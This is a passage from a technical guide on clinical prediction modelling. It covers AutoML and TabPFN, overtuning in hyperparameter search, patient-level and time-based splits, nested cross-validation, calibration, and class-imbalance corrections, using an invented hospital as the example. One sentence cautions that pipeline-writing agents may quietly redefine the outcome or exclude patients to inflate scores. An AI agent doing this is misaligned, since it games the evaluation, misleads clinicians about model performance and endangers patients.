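*TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on the version from May, describes the last step of prediction for yes-or-no outcomes. The model weights each past patient by how closely they match the new one, then takes the weighted average of their outcomes. The weights add up to 1, so if the patients who died have a total weight of 0.12, the predicted risk of death is about 12%. The model marks missing values as missing instead of filling them in. It can therefore use the fact that nobody ordered a test, but this also makes its predictions depend on doctors' habits.

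The first TabPFN handled up to 1,000 rows of clean numbers. Version 3 handles a million rows with 200 columns, or 1,000 rows with 20,000 columns. SAP (2026), which now owns Prior Labs, announced version 3.5 on 15 September, and Prior Labs' *Changelog* lists a further update in November. Rival models are close behind or ahead. *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) presents an Amazon model, also trained on artificial tables, that ranks first among single models on TabArena, a benchmark of general-purpose tables.

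On TabArena, one pass of TabPFN-3 beat tuned and combined versions of older methods. A mode that spends more computing time on each table beat AutoGluon's strongest setting, which tunes for four hours, in less than a tenth of that time. The developer ran these tests itself, and the second result comes from tables of 10,000 to 100,000 rows, far larger than the invented hospital's.

Results on medical data are more mixed. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 public biomedical datasets, including EHRs. Pretrained tabular models performed best as a group, but their advantage varied with the data and the task. Boosted trees and tuned neural networks were competitive and often performed better when training or prediction time was limited. *TabBioMed* also includes genetic and drug discovery data, so its overall ranking may not hold for EHRs alone.

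Very small datasets are a separate case, because a model trained only on artificial tables hasn't learned that high lactate is a bad sign. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) compared two general language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with TabPFN, logistic regression and tree-based methods on data about sepsis, gastric cancer and leukaemia. The other methods were trained on 10, 20 or 50 patients, and the language models received the same patients as text in the prompt. With 10 patients, both language models had a higher AUROC than every other method on all three datasets. With 20, they were still clearly ahead on two.

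The language models lost their advantage when Bigan and Dufour replaced the column names and units with codes, so the advantage came from medical knowledge rather than better statistics. The language models' probabilities were almost all close to 0 or 1 and needed recalibration. Bigan and Dufour both work for TinyPred, which may have an interest in the result, judging by its name, and they used a version of TabPFN older than version 3. The advantage was already shrinking at 50 patients, so the study gives little reason to prefer a language model for the invented hospital, which has 1,600.

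TabPFN makes it easier for a hospital of that size to check the stability of predicted risks. AutoML has to repeat its whole search on every resample, whereas TabPFN needs only one pass for each. The check is still necessary, because the artificial tables used to train TabPFN don't add to the number of deaths in the hospital's own data.

Prior Labs releases the weights of version 3.5 under non-commercial licences, so a hospital would need to check whether routine care counts as commercial use. The model also needs the past patients' data, or a stored summary of it, for every prediction. Moving the model to another site therefore means moving information about patients, whereas moving a regression with ten weights does not.

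### What the search leaves out

The formula at the start of this section assumes the outcome column is already defined. A hospital that runs the search once for each possible definition and keeps the highest score is choosing its outcome by how well a model can predict it. In Dutta and colleagues' test of the Epic sepsis model, the definition with the highest AUROC also found the fewest cases. AUROC doesn't measure how well a definition matches the patients the hospital wants to treat.

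The same applies to the choice of patients. Excluding admissions with few measurements often raises the score because the remaining patients are easier to predict, but the ward still has to care for the excluded patients. Agents that write whole pipelines may change which patients are included or how the outcome is defined, so their instructions should forbid both.

The formula also leaves out the cost of measuring a variable. A search that maximises AUROC will keep a lactate test that adds 0.001, even if nurses then have to draw blood from 1,600 patients who would not otherwise have been tested. Imrie and colleagues addressed this by running AutoPrognosis on smaller sets of variables. With eight variables, it did slightly better than QDiabetes Model C, and using more than 35 of the 109 variables brought only marginal gains.

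A hospital can also include cost in the score, for example by subtracting 0.001 from a candidate model's AUROC for every euro its tests cost per patient. An €8 lactate test would then have to raise the AUROC by more than 0.008 to stay in the model. Doctors and managers have to set this penalty themselves, because it can't be derived from the patient records.

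## Scoring the candidates without overfitting the validation data

Every validation score comes from a limited number of patients, so it depends partly on chance. An automated search therefore favours candidates that scored well by luck as well as those that predict well. As a result, the selected model's score is too high on average, and the model may even be worse than one the search had already found.

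### How much luck is in one score

Suppose the invented hospital holds out a fifth of its 2,000 admissions to score candidates. That gives it 20 deaths and 380 survivors. One candidate has a true AUROC of 0.75, which is the value it would reach on an unlimited number of new patients. On these 400 admissions it will score somewhat higher or lower. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives the standard error (SE), the typical size of that deviation:

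SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*d* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*s* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*d* × *s*)

- *A* is the true AUROC, *d* the number of deaths and *s* the number of survivors.
- *Q*₁ = *A* / (2 − *A*) approximates the chance that two random patients who died both get a higher predicted risk than one random survivor.
- *Q*₂ = 2*A*² / (1 + *A*) approximates the chance that one random patient who died gets a higher predicted risk than two random survivors.

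Here *Q*₁ is 0.600 and *Q*₂ is 0.643. The three terms in the brackets are 0.19, 0.71 and 30.46, which sum to 31.4. Dividing by the 7,600 pairs of one death and one survivor gives 0.0041, whose square root is 0.064. About 95% of such scores would fall between 0.62 and 0.88.

Nearly all of the error comes from the third term, which is roughly 0.08 divided by the number of deaths, so adding survivors barely helps. If the hospital could score the candidate on all 2,000 admissions, including 100 deaths, the standard error would fall to 0.029.

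### Why the best of many scores is too high

Now suppose the search tries 100 candidates, all with a true AUROC of 0.75. The same 400 patients score all of them, so their errors are similar. If the 20 patients who died happened to be easy to recognise, every candidate would do well. Suppose the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.9. The winner's average advantage then follows in three steps:

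1. Split each candidate's error into a part that all candidates share, with 90% of the variance, and a part of its own, with 10%.
2. The standard deviation of a candidate's own part is 0.064 × √0.1 = 0.020.
3. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and 2.5 × 0.020 = 0.05.

The winner therefore scores about 0.80 on average, although it is no better than the other 99 candidates. The shared part of the error does not affect which candidate wins, because it raises or lowers all the scores together.

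The table shows the same calculation for other searches. The right-hand column assumes five-fold cross-validation on the 1,600 admissions outside the test set, which include 80 deaths.

| Candidates tried | Average excess with 20 deaths | Average excess with 80 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.051 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.066 | 0.033 |

Trying ten times as many candidates increases the excess less than cutting the deaths from 80 to 20 does. The excess also depends on the assumed correlation between the candidates' scores. With 100 candidates and 20 deaths, it would be 0.11 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.99. Many versions of one algorithm have highly correlated errors, whereas a search across very different algorithms can produce a larger excess by chance. A hospital can estimate the correlation by resampling its validation patients and recording how the candidates'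 scores vary together.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so a search usually finds something better. Suppose the 100 true AUROCs vary around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, the winner would then have a validation AUROC of 0.82 but a true AUROC of 0.785, while the best of the 100 would have a true AUROC of 0.80. The search would improve true AUROC by 0.035 over the average candidate, about half the improvement in validation AUROC, and the winner would be 0.015 below the best candidate.

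### Overtuning and the validation gap

The example contains two faults. The first, often called meta-overfitting, is the difference between the chosen model's validation score and its performance on new patients. The second is overtuning, which makes the chosen model itself worse.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, give overtuning an exact definition. At every point in a search, one candidate leads on the validation score. Overtuning is the true performance of the best leader so far minus the true performance of the current one. An invented search shows how it works:

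| Leader after | Candidate | Validation AUROC | True AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trial | Logistic regression, default settings | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 8 trials | Logistic regression, tuned penalty | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 30 trials | Random forest | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 90 trials | Boosted trees | 0.81 | 0.75 |

After 30 trials the validation gap is 0.02, but there is no overtuning because the leader is also the best model so far. After 90 trials the gap is 0.06 and the overtuning is 0.77 − 0.75 = 0.02. Schneider and colleagues also divide overtuning by the search's largest gain over its first candidate. Here that gain was 0.03, so the relative overtuning is 0.67, which means the search has lost two thirds of its progress. A value above 1 means the hospital would have done better to keep the first candidate.

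A gap that is the same for every candidate does not affect the choice of model, because the ranking stays correct. In the example of 100 equally good candidates, the gap was 0.05 and the overtuning was zero, but a hospital that published the winning score would still mislead its doctors about the model's performance.

Not all papers use "overtuning" in this sense. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, 2025) uses it as another name for the gap.

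### How often searches overtune

Researchers described overfitting to validation data in the 1990s, and Cawley and Talbot (2010) gave the classic demonstration in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 cases each from a known distribution, so they could work out the true error of any model. On each dataset, they tuned a kernel ridge regression, which predicts a case from its similarity to the training cases, to lower its error in four-fold cross-validation. On average, the cross-validation error kept falling throughout tuning, while the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

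Cawley and Talbot then compared a simple and a flexible version of this method on 13 benchmark datasets, several of them medical. The simple version had one setting for how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the flexible version had a separate setting for every column. The flexible version was significantly better on only one dataset and significantly worse on most, although with perfect tuning it could never do worse, because giving every column the same setting produces the simple version. On heart data with 170 training patients, the flexible version had the better cross-validation score but misclassified 22.8% of the test patients, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

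Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning results to find out how common overtuning is. Each collection records both a validation and a test score for every candidate. The original researchers had used random search or a fixed grid of settings. Schneider and colleagues counted each combination of algorithm, dataset, performance measure, validation method and random seed as one run.

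Schneider and colleagues left out runs in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because relative overtuning is calculated by dividing by that improvement. This removed about 38.5% of the runs. Of the rest, about 60% had no overtuning and about 10% had severe overtuning, with a relative value above 1.

The 10% therefore covers only runs in which at least one leader clearly beat the first candidate. It excludes runs in which the first candidate was the best of all the leaders, although any change of leader in those runs could only make the model worse or leave it equally good. Overtuning also varied widely between collections. One had almost none, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and more than 15% had severe overtuning.

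Schneider and colleagues estimated what makes overtuning more likely in a collection of 14,400 runs, each of which tried 500 random candidates. The runs cover ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, four algorithms, three performance measures, three dataset sizes and four validation methods. The table converts the estimates into odds ratios, where 1 means no change and 0.5 means half the odds of any overtuning.

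| Change | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| 1,000 cases instead of 500 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 cases instead of 500 | 0.53 |
| AUROC instead of accuracy | 2.1 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | 1.2 |
| Neural network instead of elastic net | 3.3 |
| XGBoost instead of elastic net | 3.8 |
| CatBoost instead of elastic net | 5.0 |
| Five random holdouts instead of one | 0.77 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one holdout | 0.75 |
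| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 0.62 |

Elastic net is a penalised regression, and CatBoost and XGBoost are both forms of boosting. Log loss scores the predicted probabilities themselves and penalises confident errors heavily. Among runs that overtuned, relative overtuning was less than half as large with log loss as with accuracy. The odds of overtuning rose with the number of candidates and levelled off after roughly 380 of the 500 candidates.

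The ranking of algorithms is the least certain finding. In two of the other collections, boosted trees were fairly robust and neural networks overtuned more. The validation method matters because averaging over more splits makes each score less noisy.

The gap was larger than the loss in real performance. For an elastic net tuned for AUROC on 500 cases with one holdout, the estimates imply a final gap of about 0.05, while the chosen model was about 0.02 worse than the best candidate tried. These figures are rough because the analysis assumes that each factor has the same effect regardless of the others.

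Schröder and colleagues studied the gap on 64 datasets, repeating each search 100 times with 250 candidates. They separated two causes. Selection-based overfitting occurs because the best of many scores is partly due to luck, as in the calculation above. Adaptive overfitting occurs when methods such as Bayesian optimisation gradually tailor new candidates to the validation patients. They found significant adaptive overfitting on 25 of the 29 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, but on only 3 of the 16 with numerical outcomes.

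With a single holdout, Bayesian optimisation overstated the accuracy of its chosen model by an average of 3.3 percentage points across those 29 datasets. With ten-fold cross-validation, which Schröder and colleagues could run on only four datasets, the average overstatement was 1.8 points. Larger validation sets reduced the overstatement much faster for random search than for Bayesian optimisation. On one dataset, with 100 validation cases, the overstatement was 1.1 times as large for Bayesian optimisation as for random search. With 5,000 cases, it was 3.3 times as large.

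Bayesian optimisation is still worth using. Schröder and colleagues found that it produced better models than random search. In Schneider and colleagues' analysis, it made overtuning slightly more likely but about a quarter smaller.

All of these results come from general-purpose benchmark data, not hospital records. The invented hospital's validation scores may well be noisier than those from the smallest benchmark tables. If half the cases in a 500-row table have the outcome, a held-out fifth contains 50 of them, and an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of 0.049. The hospital has four times as many rows, but its held-out fifth contains only 20 deaths, so the standard error at the same AUROC is 0.064.

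### Keeping each patient on one side of the split

A validation score is also too high if the model was trained on data from the patients it is scored on. The hospital's 2,000 admissions might belong to 1,500 patients, of whom 100 came twice and 200 came three times. If the software assigns admissions to five parts at random, about 740 admissions will be scored by a model trained on another stay by the same patient. A flexible model can identify such a patient from a rare chronic disease or an unusual combination of age and laboratory values.

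When admissions from the same patient appear in both the training and validation data, the effect on the score depends on the outcome being predicted. If the model predicts readmission, patients who return often have several rows with the same outcome, so recognising them raises the score. If it predicts death, all the earlier stays of a patient who later died ended in survival, so recognising that patient lowers the predicted risk for the stay in which they died. In either case, the score doesn't measure how the model will do on patients it has never seen. The remedy is to split the data by patient rather than by admission, and to check that each part still has about the same number of deaths. Many AutoML tools split rows at random unless the user supplies a column that identifies the patient.

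### Splitting by time

A random split hides changes in staff, treatments and laboratory machines. Training on the oldest 1,600 admissions and testing on the newest 400 is closer to how the hospital will use the model.

Some patients will have admissions both before and after the date. The hospital can remove their earlier admissions from the training data. In the example this removes no deaths, because anyone who came back later had survived the earlier stay. The hospital can also keep those admissions, since the model will be used on returning patients, and report the score for new patients separately.

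Splitting by time inside the search as well leaves a small hospital with little data for training and validation. With the 1,600 admissions in five consecutive blocks, the software could train on the first block and validate on the second, then train on the first two and validate on the third, and so on. The first model would have only 16 deaths to learn from, and the oldest block would never be used for validation. A reasonable compromise is to split by patient during the search and by time for the final test.

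### Fitting every step inside the training part

In each training run, the software has to refit every step that learns from the data, including imputation, scaling, column selection, and any copying of rare cases to balance the outcome. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) describes a common mistake called incomplete resampling, in which analysts prepare the whole table once and then cross-validate only the learning algorithm. They may do this to save time, without noticing that it leaks information from the validation data into training.

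The size of the leak depends on the step. A median from all 1,600 admissions hardly differs from one from the 1,280 in the training folds, so that leak is small. Copying rows before splitting is worse, because copies of the same death can end up in both the training and validation data. Choosing columns by their association with the outcome can make a model with no predictive value look useful. Suppose the table has 300 columns of random numbers, and an analyst picks the ten most strongly associated with death across all 1,600 admissions. A regression on those ten columns would reach an AUROC of about 0.70 in five-fold cross-validation, although its true AUROC is 0.50. The textbook chapter *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains that resampling cannot measure the effect of a selection made outside it.

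Only steps that treat each admission separately, such as converting units or finding a patient's highest pulse in the first 24 hours, are safe to run on the whole table beforehand. Sauer and colleagues add that these steps must come before any step that learns from the data.

They also point out that trying out preprocessing options by hand is a form of tuning. Their example is a German project to predict the daily cost of palliative care. The project team had five preprocessing choices, each with two or four options they considered reasonable, which makes at least 32 versions of the table. An analyst who tries several versions and keeps the best has run a search, usually without recording it. The final score has to account for those attempts too.

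### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation estimates how well the whole search performs by repeating it several times, each time without the patients who will score its result. In the invented hospital, a search over 100 candidates would work like this:

1. Divide the 2,000 admissions into five outer parts, with all of a patient's admissions in the same part and about 20 deaths in each.
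2. Set one outer part aside. Run the complete search on the other 1,600 admissions, using five-fold cross-validation within them to score the candidates.
3. Train the winning candidate on all 1,600 admissions and score it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other outer parts.
5. Average the five outer scores and report the result.
6. Run the search once more on all 2,000 admissions to get the model for the ward. Ignore the winning score from this last search.

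The score describes the search procedure more than the final model, because each of the five searches may choose a different model. Sauer and colleagues consider this a disadvantage because it makes the score harder to interpret. But if five searches on overlapping patients choose five different algorithms, the data are insufficient to distinguish between them, and the hospital loses little by using the simplest.

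On the same 13 datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared tuning once on all the data before ten-fold cross-validation with nesting, which repeats the tuning inside every fold. Tuning beforehand gave a lower estimated error rate every time. The difference was 1.2 percentage points on the breast cancer data and 0.5 on the thyroid data, although the method had only two settings to tune. An AutoML system that also chooses the algorithm and the preprocessing has far more freedom to overfit the validation data.

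Some newer tools have nested cross-validation built in. A talk at PyCon DE & PyData (2026) presented Octopus, a framework for small datasets that runs other AutoML systems, including AutoGluon, inside strict nested cross-validation.

### What each scheme would report

The next table applies four schemes to the invented hospital. It assumes 100 candidates, each with a true AUROC of 0.75, and a correlation of 0.9 between their errors. It ignores the small loss from training on fewer patients.

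| Scheme | Deaths that determine the score | Average reported AUROC | Range of 95% of reports | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on one held-out fifth | 20 | 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.92 | 100 |
| Best score in five-fold cross-validation | 100 | 0.77 | 0.72 to 0.83 | 500 |
| Search on 1,600 admissions, then an untouched test set | 20 | 0.75 | 0.62 to 0.88 | 501 |
| Nested five-fold cross-validation | 100 | 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.81 | 2,505 |

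The score on the untouched test set is right on average, but with 20 deaths any single score may be far off. The best cross-validation score is biased upwards by 0.02 but would still usually be closer to the truth. This would change if there were more candidates, if they were less similar, or if the preprocessing leaked data. Nested cross-validation avoids the bias and uses all 100 deaths.

Whichever scheme the hospital uses, it should publish a confidence interval with the score. It can calculate the interval from the formula above, or by bootstrapping the held-out predictions and recalculating the AUROC for each resample. An interval from nested cross-validation will probably be a little too narrow, because the five models share most of their training patients and there is no unbiased way to estimate the variance of a cross-validation score.

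Nested cross-validation with randomly chosen parts doesn't measure change over time. The hospital can also check for this by rerunning the whole search on the oldest 1,600 admissions and scoring the winner on the newest 400. With 20 deaths, a fall from 0.75 to 0.70 would mean very little, but a fall to 0.55 would be a reason to look for something that changed.

### Costs and disputes

The obvious drawback of nesting is computing time. The 2,505 training runs in the table take about 42 minutes at one second each, and the final search adds about eight more. A system that needs four hours per search would need 24 hours for the five outer searches and the final one. Sauer and colleagues note that the inner searches can use a single holdout instead of cross-validation, since they only have to find a good candidate. The final search should then use a holdout too, because the estimate describes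 a search that uses one. However, Schneider and colleagues found that a holdout was the method most prone to overtuning. Schröder and colleagues report that auto-sklearn uses a holdout by default, so a hospital with few deaths in its data should change that setting.

A permanent test set instead leaves less data for building the model. Holding out its 20 deaths reduces the number of parameters the sample-size formula allows from 11 to 8. Sauer and colleagues therefore recommend a permanent test set only when data are plentiful or when repeating the search is impractical. Repeating it is impractical whenever people steer the search by hand, because their decisions depend on what they have just seen and cannot be repeated the same way five times. A test set is then the only sound option, and the team can use it only once. If they see a poor score, change the pipeline and score it again, the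 test set has become validation data.

According to Schneider and colleagues, earlier work on 118 datasets found that holding back a third group of patients to choose among the finalists made the chosen models worse, because it left less data for the search. They also cite a 2024 simulation study of clinical prediction models by Dunias and colleagues, which tested the popular, cautious rule of picking the simplest candidate whose score lies within one standard error of the best. With small samples or rare outcomes, the rule could produce badly miscalibrated risk estimates, whereas ordinary five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation worked well.

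Opinions differ more on reshuffling, which means drawing a new random split for every candidate instead of using the same one for all. Reshuffling prevents a candidate from winning by suiting one group of validation patients, but it also makes the candidates' errors less correlated, so comparisons between them are noisier. Schneider and colleagues found that reshuffling made overtuning slightly more common across all settings. With a single holdout and AUROC as the measure, however, it cut the odds of overtuning by about a quarter and improved the chosen model's true AUROC by 0.006. The validation gap grew by 0.055 in the same setting, so the search chose better models but its scores were more misleading. A hospital that already uses repeated cross-validation has little reason to reshuffle.

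Early stopping ends the search once further gains look smaller than the noise in the scores. This saves computing time but can miss a better candidate. In Schneider and colleagues' analysis, it reduced overtuning only a little, though they tested it only with five-fold cross-validation, where overtuning was already mild. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), validation and test results improved together throughout the search, and no method overfitted enough to need early stopping.

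Some researchers doubt that overfitting from tuning matters much in practice. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tuned eight models on each of five image, text and signal datasets, once on validation data and once on the test data, with 30 random settings per search. Tuning on the test data raised the reported accuracy in all 40 cases, but in 35 of them the average increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs. The ranking of the models hardly changed when all of them were tuned on the test data.

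This is less reassuring for a small hospital, because the increase was only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 but 1.3 to 2.8 points on a language task with 2,767 examples, the smallest dataset in the study. In the invented hospital, the winner's excess of 0.05 is smaller than the standard error of 0.064, but selection always raises the winner's score, while random error can raise or lower it.

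The rankings also held only when every model had the same advantage. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one model at a time on the test data and left its rivals unchanged, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival. A hospital makes the same unfair comparison if it compares the best validation score from its search with the score of a published bedside tool, which nobody tuned on the hospital's patients.

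## Checking the predicted risks and their use in decisions

A search that maximises AUROC looks for the model that best puts patients in order of risk. The doctors at the invented hospital need more than an order, because they will compare each patient's risk with a threshold, such as 10%, to decide whom to watch closely. Suppose the search ends with two models that each sort the 2,000 admissions into the same four groups:

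| Admissions | Deaths | Risk given by model A | Risk given by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 35% | 91% |
| 200 | 25 | 12.5% | 73% |
| 500 | 25 | 5% | 50% |
| 1,200 | 15 | 1.25% | 19% |

Model A's predicted risks match the observed deaths exactly, but Model B's add up to 720 deaths when only 100 patients died. Both models put the patients in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.81, and a search that ranks candidates by AUROC would treat them as tied.

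*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would no longer qualify for advanced surgery.

### Measures of calibration

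Several measures can tell the two models apart, though one of those below cannot:

| Measure | Ideal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed deaths ÷ expected deaths | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0 | −2.94 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.042 | 0.164 |

*Calibration in the large* compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the outcome. The simplest version divides observed deaths by expected deaths. The calibration intercept measures the same thing. It is *a* in the equation log-odds(actual) = *a* + log-odds(predicted), and a negative value means the predicted risks are too high. The ADNEX model had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women, but 23% more of them had cancer than it predicted. Calibration in the large cannot detect errors that cancel out, so a useless model that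 gave everyone a 5% risk would pass if 5% of patients died. It is also imprecise when there are few deaths. In a test set with 20 deaths, a well-calibrated model's ratio could easily fall anywhere between 0.65 and 1.53.

The *calibration slope* measures whether the risks are too spread out. It is *b* in log-odds(actual) = *a* + *b* × log-odds(predicted). A slope below 1 means that the risks are too extreme, as in an overfitted model. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a model for appendicitis in children that had an intercept of −0.06 and a slope of 0.51 at an outside hospital. Its average risk was almost right, but its individual risks were much too extreme. Model B has a slope of 1, although every risk is wrong. With 20 deaths, the slope of a model like A would vary between about 0.6 and 1.4 by chance.

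A *calibration curve* plots the observed share of deaths against the predicted risk, either for groups of patients or as a smoothed line. It can reveal errors that the intercept and slope miss, such as risks that are right at both ends and wrong in the middle. But the curve is imprecise when groups are small. If the hospital divides 400 test admissions into ten groups of 40, anywhere from one to nine patients might die in a group with a true risk of 12.5%. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 events for assessing performance. They consider the ratio and the slope sufficient when a hospital tests a model on patients like those used to build it.

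The *expected calibration error* (ECE) summarizes the grouped curve in one number. It is the average gap between the mean predicted risk and the observed share in each group, weighted by group size. The result depends on the grouping. With ten bins of equal width, 1,700 of model A's 2,000 admissions fall in the bin for risks below 10%, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. Small samples raise the ECE because gaps that arise by chance count as errors. Even model A would have an average ECE of about 0.016 on 400 new admissions sorted into its four groups.

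The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0, so lower is better. It reflects both ranking and calibration, so a poor score doesn't show which of the two is poor. When the outcome is rare, a model can score well even if it gives every patient the same risk. At the invented hospital, giving everyone a 5% risk scores 0.0475, and model A improves on this by only 12%. In data with few deaths, the outcomes of a few patients can determine which of two models scores better.

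### How corrections for rare outcomes distort the risks

Model B's risks look like those of a model trained with "balanced" class weights, a common option in machine learning software. Only 5% of the patients died, so an algorithm can be right 95% of the time by predicting survival for everyone. To counter this, balanced weights give the deaths and the survivors equal total weight in training. At the invented hospital, each death gets a weight of 10 and each survivor a weight of 0.526.

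With a weight of 10 for each death and 0.526 for each survivor, the group of 500 admissions with 25 deaths counts as 25 × 10 = 250 deaths and 475 × 0.526 = 250 survivors. The algorithm therefore learns a risk of 50% for this group instead of 5%. The weights multiply the odds of death by 10 ÷ 0.526 = 19 in every group.

Resampling to equal numbers of deaths and survivors has the same effect, because the algorithm learns from data in which half the patients die. Random undersampling discards survivors, random oversampling duplicates the records of patients who died, and SMOTE creates synthetic records by interpolating between similar patients who died.

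van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested the three resampling methods with logistic regression. They first used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian tumour, 20% of them malignant. With or without resampling, the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80. The calibration intercept was about 0.05 without resampling and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. Balancing the training data should multiply the odds by 4.2 here, which corresponds to an intercept of −1.44.

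The researchers then simulated 24 situations, 2,000 times each, with 2,500 or 5,000 patients, 3 to 24 predictors, and an outcome in 30%, 10% or 1% of patients. Resampling never gave a higher median AUROC than the original data, and undersampling often gave a lower one. Resampling also made the predicted risks too high, with median calibration intercepts at or below −0.7 for the 30% outcome, −2.1 for the 10% outcome and −4.5 for the 1% outcome. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent oversampling, also made the risks too extreme.

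Resampling made the classifications more balanced. When the researchers flagged women with a predicted risk above 50%, the models without resampling found about 30% of the cancers, while those with resampling found 69% to 75%. Lowering the threshold to 19% for the models without resampling had a similar effect without changing the predicted risks.

Researchers sometimes overlook the option of lowering the classification threshold. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction for High Health Care Utilizers* dropped its models trained without oversampling because they classed almost nobody as a case, although random oversampling had not improved the AUROC.

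### Tests with other algorithms

AutoML systems try many algorithms besides logistic regression. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated 18 situations with six algorithms, including random forests and XGBoost. On average, no model trained on corrected data was better calibrated than the models trained on the original data. They found the same overestimation of risk in real intensive care data, using 976 patients to build the models and 33,122 to test them.

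The effect on ranking was less uniform. When 2% of patients had the outcome, undersampling raised the AUROC of a random forest from 0.78 to 0.82 and that of a support vector machine from 0.71 to 0.84. However, plain logistic regression reached 0.84 without any correction.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with about 606,000 patients. The typical change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01, and the Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. Their study included AutoGluon, which they used to find undiagnosed diabetes in 45,431 people, 4% of whom had it:

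| Training data for AutoGluon | AUROC | Brier score | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.027 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Undersampled | 0.84 | 0.183 | −3.51 | 1.01 |
| Oversampled | 0.82 | 0.029 | −1.36 | 0.62 |
| SMOTE | 0.73 | 0.031 | −2.04 | 0.17 |

A user who looked only at the AUROC would see no difference between the first two rows. The third and fourth rows have Brier scores close to the original's, although their predicted risks are much too extreme.

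Training on the original data doesn't guarantee accurate risks either. In the same study, a random forest trained this way to predict low blood sugar in intensive care had a calibration slope of 0.11. Its Brier score was 0.016, only slightly better than the 0.018 from giving every patient the average risk. A logistic regression for cardiovascular death, also trained on the original data, had a calibration intercept of −3.30. Balanced weights would produce roughly that value, so its training may already have reweighted the rare outcome.

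Not every study has found that resampling leaves ranking unchanged. *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance* found significant increases for most algorithms, with AUROCs of up to 0.93 and precision of up to 0.86, though its models overestimated the risks. Gains that large could also arise if copied or synthetic patients ended up in the test data. *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation* (Blagus and Lusa, 2015) examined how combining resampling with cross-validation can produce overoptimistic results.

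Two recent clinical studies found little or no benefit from resampling. In *Establishment and validation of a machine learning-based predictive model for in-hospital mortality*, which covers heart attack patients with diabetes, the external AUROC was 0.846 without SMOTE and 0.845 with it. *Externally validated explainable machine learning for postoperative recurrence prediction in early-stage NSCLC* is closer in size to the invented hospital, with 52 lung cancer recurrences among 723 patients. Its undersampled model had an external AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.65 for the model trained on all patients, but the 95% confidence interval for the undersampled model was 0.53 to 0.83. *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models* is the protocol for a review that will pool studies from 2009 to 2024 and may establish how often and when resampling helps.

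### Undoing the distortion

If the hospital knows how much the weights multiplied the odds, it can divide the odds by the same number. For a shown risk *q* and a factor of 19, the corrected risk is

*q* / (*q* + 19 × (1 − *q*))

Model B's 73% becomes 0.731 / (0.731 + 19 × 0.269) = 0.125, which is model A's risk for the same patients. After resampling, the factor is the odds of death in the resampled data divided by the odds in the original data. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues derived a correction of this kind in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*. Models that used it were generally better calibrated than those that relied on resampling alone, and ranked patients equally well.

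A hospital that doesn't know the factor can estimate it by fitting a new intercept. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues did this on the original training data, which brought the median calibration intercept back to between −0.07 and 0.03. A new intercept moves all the risks up or down but doesn't correct their spread. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations with a 2% outcome, XGBoost had a median calibration slope of 0.84 without correction and 0.25 with oversampling, and fitting a new intercept changed neither slope.

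Logistic recalibration, also known as Platt scaling, estimates a slope as well as an intercept. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits a step function that never decreases. Both need predictions for patients the model was not trained on, which the hospital can get from the held-out parts of its cross-validation. With 80 deaths, logistic recalibration is safer because it estimates only two parameters. The hospital should test the correction on patients who were not used to fit it. In the appendicitis study, recalibration brought the slope from 0.51 to about 1, but the team fitted and scored the correction on the same patients, so the result does not show how well it would work on new ones. Recalibration at a new hospital raises further problems, such as a different death rate.

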